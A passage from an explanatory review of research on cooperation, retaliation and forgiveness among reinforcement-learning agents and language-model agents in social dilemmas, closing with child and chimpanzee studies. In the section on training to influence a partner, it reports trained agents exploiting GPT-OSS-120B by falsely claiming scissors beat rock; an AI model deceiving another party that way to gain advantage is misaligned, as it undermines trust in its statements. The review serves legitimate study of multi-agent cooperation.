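In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave some agents a penalty for earning less than others and some a penalty for earning more. In one test, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Pressing it reduced inequality but brought the poorer agent no apples, and agents penalized for earning less pressed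 it anyway. Agents penalized for earning more also reduced inequality, but by giving their own apples away, even when this could only lower their extrinsic reward.

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses an idea from social psychology to describe the effect of such terms. The rules of a game set a "given matrix" of payoffs, but each player acts on an "effective matrix" that reflects how it evaluates those payoffs. A game that is a prisoner's dilemma in the given matrix can be a different game, or no dilemma at all, in the effective matrix.

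### Two rewards in one round

Suppose an agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own, where w is a weight, not the chance of another round. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating adds 3w to the agent's reward through the partner's gain and subtracts 1. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by cooperating whenever w is above 1/3, or c/b in general, whatever its partner does.

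Inequity aversion works differently. The formula comes from a 1999 paper by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For N players with payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's modified reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players j. The weight α penalises falling behind and β penalises being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

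An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves its partner with −1. The difference is 4, so its modified reward is 3 − 4β, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if β is above 1/4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −1 − 4α and defecting gives 0, so defecting is better for any α. An agent with β above 1/4 therefore cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector.

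| Agent's move | Partner's move | Own payoff | Reward with w = 1/2 | Reward with α = 1, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with w = 1/2 cooperates unconditionally. Against a permanent defector, it loses 1 per round, but its modified reward is 0.5. Because defecting would give it a lower modified reward, further training with this partner will not teach it to stop cooperating.

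Inequity aversion in both agents turns the donation game into a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The players move at the same time, so each has to act on what it expects the other to do. With the weights in the table, an agent cooperates only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 5/6. Without envy (α = 0), that threshold drops to 1/2. Envy therefore makes an agent harder to exploit, but it also makes cooperation harder to restore after a defection.

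### When a partner has no reason to exploit

Adding a partner's payoff to an agent's reward is much safer in games that are stag hunts from the start. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents on a game that gave each player 2 if both hunted and gave 1 to a player that foraged. A lone hunter received less than a forager, and they varied how much less.

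If a lone hunter gets −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it believes its partner will hunt with a probability above 3/4. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally also counts the harm its foraging would do to a partner hunting alone, and it hunts if it believes that probability is above 3/8. After a partner has failed to hunt a few times, this agent can be much more doubtful than the selfish one and still hunt.

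Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that increasing either player's concern for the other enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which a pair learns to hunt stag. In their simulations, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The selfish partner also learns to hunt because hunting is the best reply to a hunter, whereas in the donation game a selfish agent's best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect.

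A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. Among five agents, it helped a great deal at the centre of a star-shaped network, but little when every agent played with every other. In a game where the lowest effort among the five players determined everyone's result, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

Whether one prosocial agent helps also depends on how agents explore. In a grid-based hunt, catching the stag together earned each agent 5 points, but an agent that touched it alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so agents acting at random mostly met it alone. One prosocial agent learned to avoid it, much as a selfish one would. In another grid game, agents could wait for plants to mature, which then rewarded both players. Agents moving at random often reached mature plants, and one prosocial agent helped.

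Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfish play is better when the partner doesn't adapt.

### Guilt and envy over many steps

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would give little information. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. At each step, an agent's total is γλ times its previous total plus its new reward, where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can see all the totals.

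Because the total fades gradually, a very small guilt weight can have a large effect. The best results came with α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. If totals keep 97.5 per cent of their value at each step, an agent that starts level with the others and picks one extra apple gets a penalty of 0.05 immediately and about 2 over the following steps, twice what the apple was worth.

Running totals could also change what happens after a mistaken defection. Suppose A and B are inequity-averse, their totals don't fade, and each maximises its modified reward for the current round. B defects once by mistake and moves 4 ahead. In the next round, A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B expects this, it can defect and incur a penalty of 4β for staying 4 ahead, or cooperate, lose 1 and let A draw level. If β is above 1/4, B cooperates, their totals become equal, and mutual cooperation is an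 equilibrium again. These agents can therefore stop after one retaliation, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep taking turns defecting. If B always defects, A never draws level and keeps defecting too. This is only a calculation for the donation game, and learning agents might not find the same solution.

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five. In Cleanup, ordinary learners failed to keep the apples growing. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's reward rose. Envy did not help, because fining a free-rider doesn't teach it that cleaning is worthwhile.

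In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent in five was enough to stop the others from stripping the patches. It fined agents that took too many apples, using a beam that reduced its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. The group then harvested sustainably but lost a large part of its reward to fines.

Delaying either penalty removed its benefit. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these terms work partly as an early warning, because they penalise a defection long before the apples run out. If so, some of the improvement comes from making a distant consequence easier to learn about, which would not require concern for others.

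### How guilt fails in a group

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup needed a group made up of them. A guilty agent can be exploited in a group, even though it defects against a defector in the two-player case, because in a group it also compares itself with the members that are still cooperating.

In the earlier example, where each of five agents could contribute 1 point to a shared good, contributing lowers an agent's own reward by 0.4 after counting its share of the return. If m of the other four contribute and the agent does not, it ends up 1 point ahead of each contributor and its penalty is βm/4. With β = 0.6 and no envy, the agent contributes when three others do, because the penalty for not contributing would be 0.45, but stops when only two do, because the penalty falls to 0.3.

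One free-rider can therefore exploit the four contributors indefinitely. If a second agent stops contributing, the remaining three stop as well. Adding an envy weight of 0.5 protects contributors from exploitation, but it also makes everyone stop contributing after the first defection.

### Who ends up doing the work

Social value orientation (SVO) can produce either kind of response. In psychology, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains, the term describes how a person prefers to divide resources with others: a competitive person maximises the difference between the two outcomes, a prosocial one the total, and an altruistic one the other person's share. McKee and colleagues turned this into a target angle. An agent's reward angle is

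θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and its modified reward is its own reward minus w times the distance between θ and its target. A selfish agent has a target of 0°, an altruist 90°, and an agent that wants equal rewards 45°.

Adding 1 to every payoff in the donation game keeps the angles from turning negative. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both have an angle of 45°, while exploiting a partner gives 0° and being exploited gives 90°. If w is above 4/π (about 1.27, with angles in radians), an agent with a 45° target cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, while one with a 90° target cooperates with both.

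McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Their equality measure is 1 if every agent earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: group reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
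|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Cleanup. This fits the donation-game example, where mutual defection satisfies a preference for equality just as well as mutual cooperation does.

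Groups made up entirely of altruists earned far more, but a few agents took most of the reward. An altruist reaches its target when others earn much more than it does, so the whole group can't reach it at once. Most agents did the unrewarded work, and the rest specialised in eating the apples. McKee and colleagues compare this to the "lazy agent" problem in teams that share a single reward. Du and colleagues explain that this problem arises because, when one agent acts usefully and another does not, it is impossible to tell from a shared reward which of them earned it. McKee and colleagues also observe that agents that specialise in the prosocial work keep doing it even when the make-up of their group changes radically, which is a serious problem for cooperation after a defection.

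They respond by varying the agents' preferences. The varied population with an average target of 75° beat the uniform altruists in Cleanup and shared its reward much more equally in both games. But this comparison changes the average as well as the variety, so less extreme altruism could explain much of the improvement. At 45°, the only average they tested with both kinds of population, variety made little difference in either game. Better evidence for variety comes from HarvestPatch, where a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median agent's reward in populations with high averages. They found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

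### When agents have unequal incentives

Comparing rewards can also make an agent defect against a partner that is cooperating. Suppose the donation game gives one player half the usual payoffs and the other player 1.5 times the usual payoffs. If both cooperate, the poorer player gets 1 and the richer one gets 3. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, the poorer player's modified reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If it defects, it gets 1.5, its partner gets −1.5, and its modified reward is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so it does better by defecting. The same agent would have cooperated with this partner in the ordinary game, but it responds to the unequal payoffs as it would to a defection.

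*Fairness over Equality* reports similar failures among trained agents. In a ten-agent version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The low-earning inequity-averse agents stopped moving, and the high earners collected the apples. With SVO rewards, the low earners seem to have aimed their beams at the high earners, since removing a high earner narrowed the gap.

The proposed solution has two main parts. First, it rescales each agent's running total to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values that agent has had so far in the episode. In the unequal donation game, rescaling by the full range of payoffs gives both players 0.75 for mutual cooperation, so neither is behind. Second, it gives agents with more influence a larger social weight. Rescaling alone is not enough in the donation game because the players gain different amounts from defecting. A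 player that exploits its partner is now 1 ahead, but defecting gains the poorer player 0.5 and the richer one 1.5, so guilt weights of just over 0.5 and 1.5, respectively, would be enough to deter them.

In a version of Coins with unequal rewards, agents with the corrected rewards learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners. A third change lets agents share estimates of each other's totals when they meet, so they no longer need to see everyone's rewards at every step.

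However, using only rewards from the current episode can make an agent that earns very little appear to be doing as well as a partner that is exploiting it. As long as the agent's running total keeps rising, it is at the top of its own range, however small it is. The designer also has to choose the extra weights in advance.

### Can selection favour an other-regarding reward?

Exploitation also affects which rewards survive if they have to compete. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a small neural network turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned from the sum of this and their own reward, while a slower evolutionary process copied and altered the more successful networks.

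Without any such network, agents earned a total reward of 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is roughly what five agents get by picking every apple as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own reward network made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Evolution scored each agent on the apples it collected itself, so a network that led its agent to clean for others would usually score lower than one that let it collect apples.

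Two changes solved this problem. One was to match agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators played with each other. This requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which agents don't usually have. The other was to give all five players in an episode the same reward network and score that network on the group's total reward, while still judging each agent's policy on its own reward. With the shared network, randomly formed groups did about as well as the hand-designed inequity-averse agents.

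In both cases, the experimenters protected cooperators by controlling who played together or what rewards they shared. Agents with a shared network never played with a partner whose reward did not include their outcomes, so their success does not show that they could cope with one.

The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way for agents to also check that others weren't taking too many apples.

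### Reciprocity from uncertain preferences

Baker (2020) argues in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that training every agent to be prosocial also leaves them with no experience of defection, so nobody can be confident about how they will respond to it. Instead, he used other-regarding rewards during training and removed them afterwards.

In the two-player version, agents played a repeated game equivalent to a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. On average, each agent kept its own reward in half of the episodes and received a random mixture of its own and its partner's rewards in the other half. An agent that gives its partner's payoff more than half the weight of its own does best by cooperating, whatever its partner does. An agent's weights meet this condition in three-quarters of the mixed-reward episodes, or three-eighths of all episodes.

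The agents saw only a noisy version of these weights. Each had its own random noise level, so one might know the weights almost exactly while the other had little idea of them. An agent that cannot tell from the weights whether its partner is selfish has to judge from the partner's moves, as in the later experiments of Weis and colleagues.

Baker then tested the agents on the ordinary game, with no reward sharing and no uncertainty. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Those trained with random, uncertain sharing cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more often against a permanent defector than against an unconditional cooperator. Variations of the training showed which parts mattered:

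- When both agents received identical noisy information, they ended in mutual defection and never became reciprocal.
- When they had the same noise level but saw different noisy values, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a permanent defector.
- When sharing agents split their rewards almost equally and knew it, reciprocity never emerged.
- Replacing an agent with an earlier version of itself 10 per cent of the time made reciprocity much more stable.

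Of the results here, these best answer the objection that other-regarding agents are easy to exploit. The reward sharing got cooperation started, and the uncertainty gave agents a reason to make it conditional. The agents still cooperated without any other-regarding term in their inputs, following a policy they had learned under different rewards, so their cooperation also isn't evidence of what they "care" about.

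The agents could also respond to what a partner had done to others. Baker tested groups of three in which one agent sat out until the last round, then played against a fixed strategy it had watched play against the third agent. It usually defected if the strategy always defected and cooperated if the strategy always cooperated. Keeping track of several partners was harder. After cooperating with one agent and then watching it play against a defector, some agents cooperated up to 60 per cent more with their earlier partner than with the defector, but they were far from consistent.

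Agents sometimes cooperated at another's expense. In a physical simulation with three agents and enough food for two, pairs formed alliances that kept the third away from the food, and one agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. In Cleanup and Harvest, the same training raised the group's reward, but uncertainty made no difference. It is therefore unclear whether those agents learned reciprocity or just became more generous.

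Baker mainly tested agents with partners that always cooperated or always defected, and counted the agent's defections over ten rounds. In one comparison, a single extra defection against the partner that always defected was enough for a policy to count as reciprocal. Such a policy could be very forgiving or never forgive, so these tests don't show whether cooperation would recover after a single lapse.

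## Language-model agents after a defection

Most of the agents described so far started with random policies and learned to cooperate or defect entirely from the rewards of one game. A language model already has tendencies before it plays, because its developers trained it first to continue human text, some of which describes revenge, forgiveness and the prisoner's dilemma, and then to follow instructions and be helpful. A researcher writes the rules, payoffs and past moves into a prompt, and the model replies with its next move.

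A language model's parameters stay fixed during the game, so it is a frozen policy, but it can change its behaviour within a conversation because the prompt can contain every previous move. Some researchers only prompt existing models, which shows the behaviour that general training produced. Others train a model further by reinforcement learning in a social dilemma, which can replace that behaviour.

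### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

The best-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with other models and with scripted partners. Each player earned 8 points a round for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 10 and its partner nothing. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

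Against a partner that defected once, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round. This looks like grim trigger, and two other results support that reading. GPT-4 never defected against a partner that always cooperated, so the single defection must have changed its behaviour. Against a partner that always defected, it defected in every round after the first, whereas win-stay lose-shift would have cooperated every second round.

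GPT-4 scored higher by refusing to forgive because this partner never retaliated. It earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating again from the second round, while the partner earned 10 instead of 82. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defecting is the equilibrium in a game with a known last round, so GPT-4's play was not a mistake for a selfish player, although it lowered the pair's combined score.

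GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds even when the prompt stated that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, so it had not simply missed the pattern. It started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own also slightly increased mutual cooperation in games with people, but the people's scores did not rise.

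*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports that in five-round games, GPT-4 rarely cooperated after a round of mutual defection, whether its instructions described it as selfish or as concerned with fairness. However, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do in the repeated game. GPT-4's unforgiving play under particular prompts was therefore not typical of language models in general.

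### Exploitability, forgiveness and retaliation

An overall cooperation rate cannot separate a forgiving model from one that has never met a defection. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, measured three more specific rates in ten-round games:

- The exploitability rate is how often the model cooperates with a partner that always defects.
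- The forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates after a partner that moves at random has defected and then cooperated.
- The retaliation rate is how often it defects in response to a defection by the random partner.

This forgiveness rate differs from the probability q used so far because it is measured after the partner has returned to cooperation. The closest equivalent of q is 1 minus the retaliation rate. Tit-for-tat has q = 0 but gets a perfect forgiveness score.

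Ong and colleagues tested Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, before and after "steering" it. They compared the network's internal activity on contrasting prompts to find a direction that corresponded to a personality trait, such as agreeableness, and then shifted the activity in that direction while the model played. The table sets their median results beside the rates that fixed strategies would produce, leaving aside the first round:

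| Player | Exploitability | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, unsteered | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, steered towards agreeableness | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On these three rates, the unsteered model matches both grim trigger and permanent defection. Ong and colleagues also measured how often the model defected against a partner that always cooperated, which helps a little to distinguish the two. Steering towards agreeableness lowered the median to zero, so the unsteered model must have defected against some partners that had not provoked it. Its lack of forgiveness may therefore be partly a general tendency to defect.

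Ong and colleagues conclude that agreeableness makes a model easier to exploit. In their game, players serve 1 year in prison each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player serves 5 years and the other goes free. If the medians are treated as averages, the agreeable model would defect against a permanent defector in 56% of rounds, so the defector would serve 0.56 × 3 = 1.68 years a round. The defector would serve only 1 year a round if it cooperated instead. Against a defector, the agreeable model serves about 3.9 years a round, compared with 3 for the unsteered model, but its partner still has a reason to cooperate.

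### Newer models and the rules of the game

More recent models seem less inclined to cooperate by default. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. When each dilemma was played only once, both large and small models defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. This was not retaliation, because there was no earlier move to respond to.

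The models cooperated more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules. Repeating the game helped, but cooperation fell drastically when partners varied. The pricing programs and many of the Trading Game agents also failed with partners they had not trained with. The two most effective changes, contracts and mediators, reduce the need to respond to a defection.

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector transfers 1.5 to its partner, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. A mediator chooses actions for the players that delegate to it. If it cooperates when both delegate and defects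 when only one delegates, a player can delegate without any risk of exploitation.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms. The models mostly justified their choices by their own expected payoffs, which suggests that many newer models cooperate only when the rules make it profitable.

### A forced defection in round 6

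*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a forced-defection test with a recent model, Google's Gemini Pro. Two agents act as firms that each choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, the first earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). Selfish firms would each produce 5 units and earn 25. If both produce only 3.75 units, each earns about 28.1.

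The agents started by producing 5, and one cut its output in the second round. The other followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters forced one agent to produce 5.625, the most profitable quantity against a partner producing 3.75. The other raised its output to 5. In round 7, the experimenters made the defector produce only 2.5, which Yao and colleagues describe as an apology. Its partner returned to 3.75.

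By retaliating with an output of 5, the agent lowered its own profit by only 0.1 and its partner's by about 1.8. Its most profitable response to the partner's output of 5.625 would have been about 4.7. After the apology, the agent could have earned about 39.1 by producing 6.25, but it produced 3.75 and earned 32.8. Unlike GPT-4, it did not take full advantage of its partner's return to cooperation.

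Yao and colleagues present one run of this test and don't say how many times they repeated it, so the result shows that such a recovery can happen but not how often. The timing is also puzzling, because the firms are supposed to choose simultaneously, yet the agent's retaliation and its return to cooperation each appear in the same round as the partner's move that prompted it.

The prompt may also explain part of the behaviour. In a related game about sharing a resource, Yao and colleagues instructed an agent to match a cooperative partner and punish one that exploited it. If the firms received similar instructions, the agent was following a strategy the experimenters had written. Because the partner produced much less than its cooperative share in round 7, the test cannot show whether the agent would have forgiven a partner that only went back to 3.75, or one that kept producing too much.

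### Selfishness near the end

Cooperation also broke down without a forced defection as the known last round approached. In round 9, one of Yao and colleagues' agents raised its output to 4.5 while its partner was still producing 3.75. In the final round it produced 5.25, the most profitable quantity for that round alone. The agents mentioned the number of rounds left in their written reasoning.

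Yao and colleagues model this as a steady decline in the weight an agent gives to its partner's profit, in proportion to the rounds remaining. Their own estimates suggest a more sudden change, with agents cooperating fully until shortly before the end. In a ten-round game, the formula allows a weight of at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but they inferred weights of 1.0 and 0.6 from the agents' choices.

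Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. Gemini Pro's defection is closer than GPT-4's behaviour to what game theory predicts for selfish players, though the two experiments used different games and prompts.

It is harder to test how an agent responds to its partner when the agent knows which round is the last. If an agent defects in round 9 after its partner defected in round 8, it may be retaliating, or it may have been about to defect anyway because the game was nearly over. An experimenter can make the partner defect early, as Yao and colleagues did, or hide when the game will end. Tewolde and colleagues hid the ending by deciding at random after each round whether to play another.

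### A greedy newcomer

In a group, agents can also talk to a defector. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then talk as a group. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

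If each of the five agents takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Suppose that one agent takes 30 tons instead. Only 30 tons remain, which double to 60. If everyone then goes back to taking 10 tons, the stock falls to 10 and recovers only to 20, which is too little for each agent to take 10 tons again. To refill the lake in one month, the five would have to take just 2 tons each. After a large defection, someone has to take less than the normal catch for the lake to recover.

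Piatti and colleagues tested this situation with GPT-4o, the most successful of the 15 models they tried. Four agents spent three months together before a fifth joined. Its instructions were to maximise its own profit without regard for the others, and it knew nothing of any norm they had formed. The comparison is with ordinary groups of five:

| Measure | Ordinary group | Group with a greedy newcomer |
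|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of catches (100 = equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

Across three scenarios with five runs each, the ordinary groups survived in 8 of 15 runs and the groups with a newcomer survived in 5. A difference of three runs is weak evidence that the newcomer reduced survival, but catches and equality also fell, which suggests that it harmed the groups. Because the ordinary groups failed in nearly half of their runs, some of the failures with a newcomer would probably have happened without it.

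In one successful run, the newcomer took a large share in the fourth month, then reduced its catch after the original agents explained their norm to it. No agent had to stop fishing or impose a fine. Players of a donation game cannot respond to a defection by explaining a norm. Communication also reduced overuse of the resource more generally, by 21 per cent. However, the newcomer was a model trained to be responsive to requests, and an agent more committed to its own profit might not have reduced its catch. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so these survival rates are weak evidence of how current models would do.

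### Training with moral rewards

Reinforcement learning can change a model's habits, which prompting leaves in place. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories, as they had already done with small agents. One reward was utilitarian, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another was deontological, or rule-based, and penalized the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

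Like the earlier rewards that gave enough weight to a partner's payoff, the utilitarian reward favours cooperation even with a partner that always defects. The deontological reward is zero for both moves after a partner defects, so it gives the model no reason to retaliate or to forgive. The model's response then depends on its earlier behaviour and on how training in other situations happens to affect it.

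The training partner matters as well. Tennant and colleagues trained their model against tit-for-tat, so it never faced an unprovoked defection or a partner that kept defecting after it cooperated. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that models with moral training may cooperate more, but that selfish partners may also find them easier to exploit.

### Training to influence a partner

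Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own reward. All of them ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma they started out more cooperative but drifted towards defection, so the habits they had acquired from human text did not prevent it. Piche and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that favours helping a partner when recent play has gone well.

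The agents also played two bargaining games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In Split No-Comm, two agents repeatedly divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to each agent. They propose divisions without talking, and if both claim everything, they share equally. Cooperating means leaving an item to whichever agent values it more. In Trust-and-Split, the agents exchange messages before dividing coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents can therefore cooperate only if they tell the truth about their hands.

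In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a permanent defector. The average rewards in the bargaining games were:

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
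| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against a defector, the trained agents earned nearly as much as they would have by defecting from the start. They partly exploited unconditional cooperators in both bargaining games.

Piche and colleagues also show a recovery. In one game of Trust-and-Split, an agent responded to a greedy proposal by making one itself in round 7, then returned to cooperation in round 9, only after its partner had done so. This behavior is much like tit-for-tat. The example doesn't show how often two trained agents would recover from a lapse, or whether either would cooperate first.

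A further experiment tested whether new learners would benefit from learning to exploit a frozen agent. Those trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it, as ordinary learners had with amTFT and RQA agents. Those trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model without that training, learned to exploit it. One method was to claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted proposals based on that claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

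However, the training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the averages in the table include such failures. In Split No-Comm, for example, if two runs earned 82.5, the score for mutual defection, the other six must have averaged about 119 out of a maximum of about 128. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

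### Are the models recalling famous games?

The training text of language models almost certainly includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments. A model that retaliates and then forgives may therefore be repeating a well-known answer, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

Akata and colleagues checked for this by replacing the names of the moves with arbitrary letters, reversing their order, describing the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and trying two cover stories. With the partner that defected once, mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two of the combinations of letters and payoffs. Both exceptions used coins, so the wording had some effect, but GPT-4's failure to return to cooperation didn't depend on the words "cooperate" and "defect".

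New labels don't change the payoffs, however, so a model could still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from those four numbers. Piche and colleagues provide better evidence because, besides a prisoner's dilemma with moves called A and B, they used bargaining games that have no famous solution to recall. When they prompted an untrained model to play like tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the bargaining games. Trained agents succeeded in both. Recall may therefore explain how a prompted model plays the prisoner's dilemma, but it is a poor explanation for what the trained agents learned.

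*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce average human behaviour in published games. This match could reflect the published results themselves, so the study also preregistered predictions for games outside the original set, which later experiments with people can test.

It is less clear whether the effects of moral training generalise. Tennant and colleagues disguised their training game too, and their model carried its moral behaviour over to other games. But *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were so similar to the training game that success in them is weak evidence of a general moral principle. A model could succeed by learning which of two moves to choose in a small table of payoffs, and that rule would be of little use in a shared fishery or a negotiation.

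## Re-engaging a partner, and what it shows about motive

Children and apes can point, call out or hand over a tool to bring back a partner who has stopped cooperating, which players of the donation game cannot do. Psychologists treat these attempts as possible evidence of joint commitment, an undertaking to pursue a goal together. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) summarises the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, in which neither of two people who have made a joint commitment can cancel it alone, and each is entitled to demand that the other continue.

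### An adult who stops halfway

The best-known experiment comes from Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*. They tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months, each with an adult partner, on four tasks that one person could not do alone:

- In the elevator task, one partner pushed up a cylinder and held it there while the other reached in for a toy.
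- In the tube task, the partners pulled on handles at opposite ends of a long tube to open it and get a toy.
- In the double-tube game, one partner slid a block down one of two tubes and the other caught it in a tin can.
- In the trampoline game, the partners held opposite sides of a cloth-covered ring and made a block bounce on it.

Once a child had succeeded at a task, the adult stopped in the middle of each of the next two trials. For 15 seconds he looked at the child but did not respond to anything the child did, and then he started again. There were 249 interruptions in all.

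Warneken and colleagues ran similar tests on three young chimpanzees, two aged 51 months and one aged 33 months. Humans had raised all three, and their partner was a caretaker they knew well. The problem-solving tasks offered food instead of toys. The researchers classified each interruption by what the child or chimpanzee did for most of it:

| Main behaviour during the interruption | Children, 18 months | Children, 24 months | Chimpanzees |
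|---|---|---|---|
| Left the task or just played with the apparatus | 23% | 17% | 8 of 22 |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29% | 22% | 11 of 22 |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% | 3 of 22 |
| Tried to re-engage the adult | 22% | 38% | 0 of 22 |

Even the older children spent most interruptions doing something other than re-engaging the adult, but many made brief attempts, such as pointing at the apparatus, pushing a handle towards him or telling him to lift the cylinder. If these attempts are counted, children communicated with the adult about the task in roughly 60 per cent of interruptions. Every child did so at least once, while none of the chimpanzees ever did.

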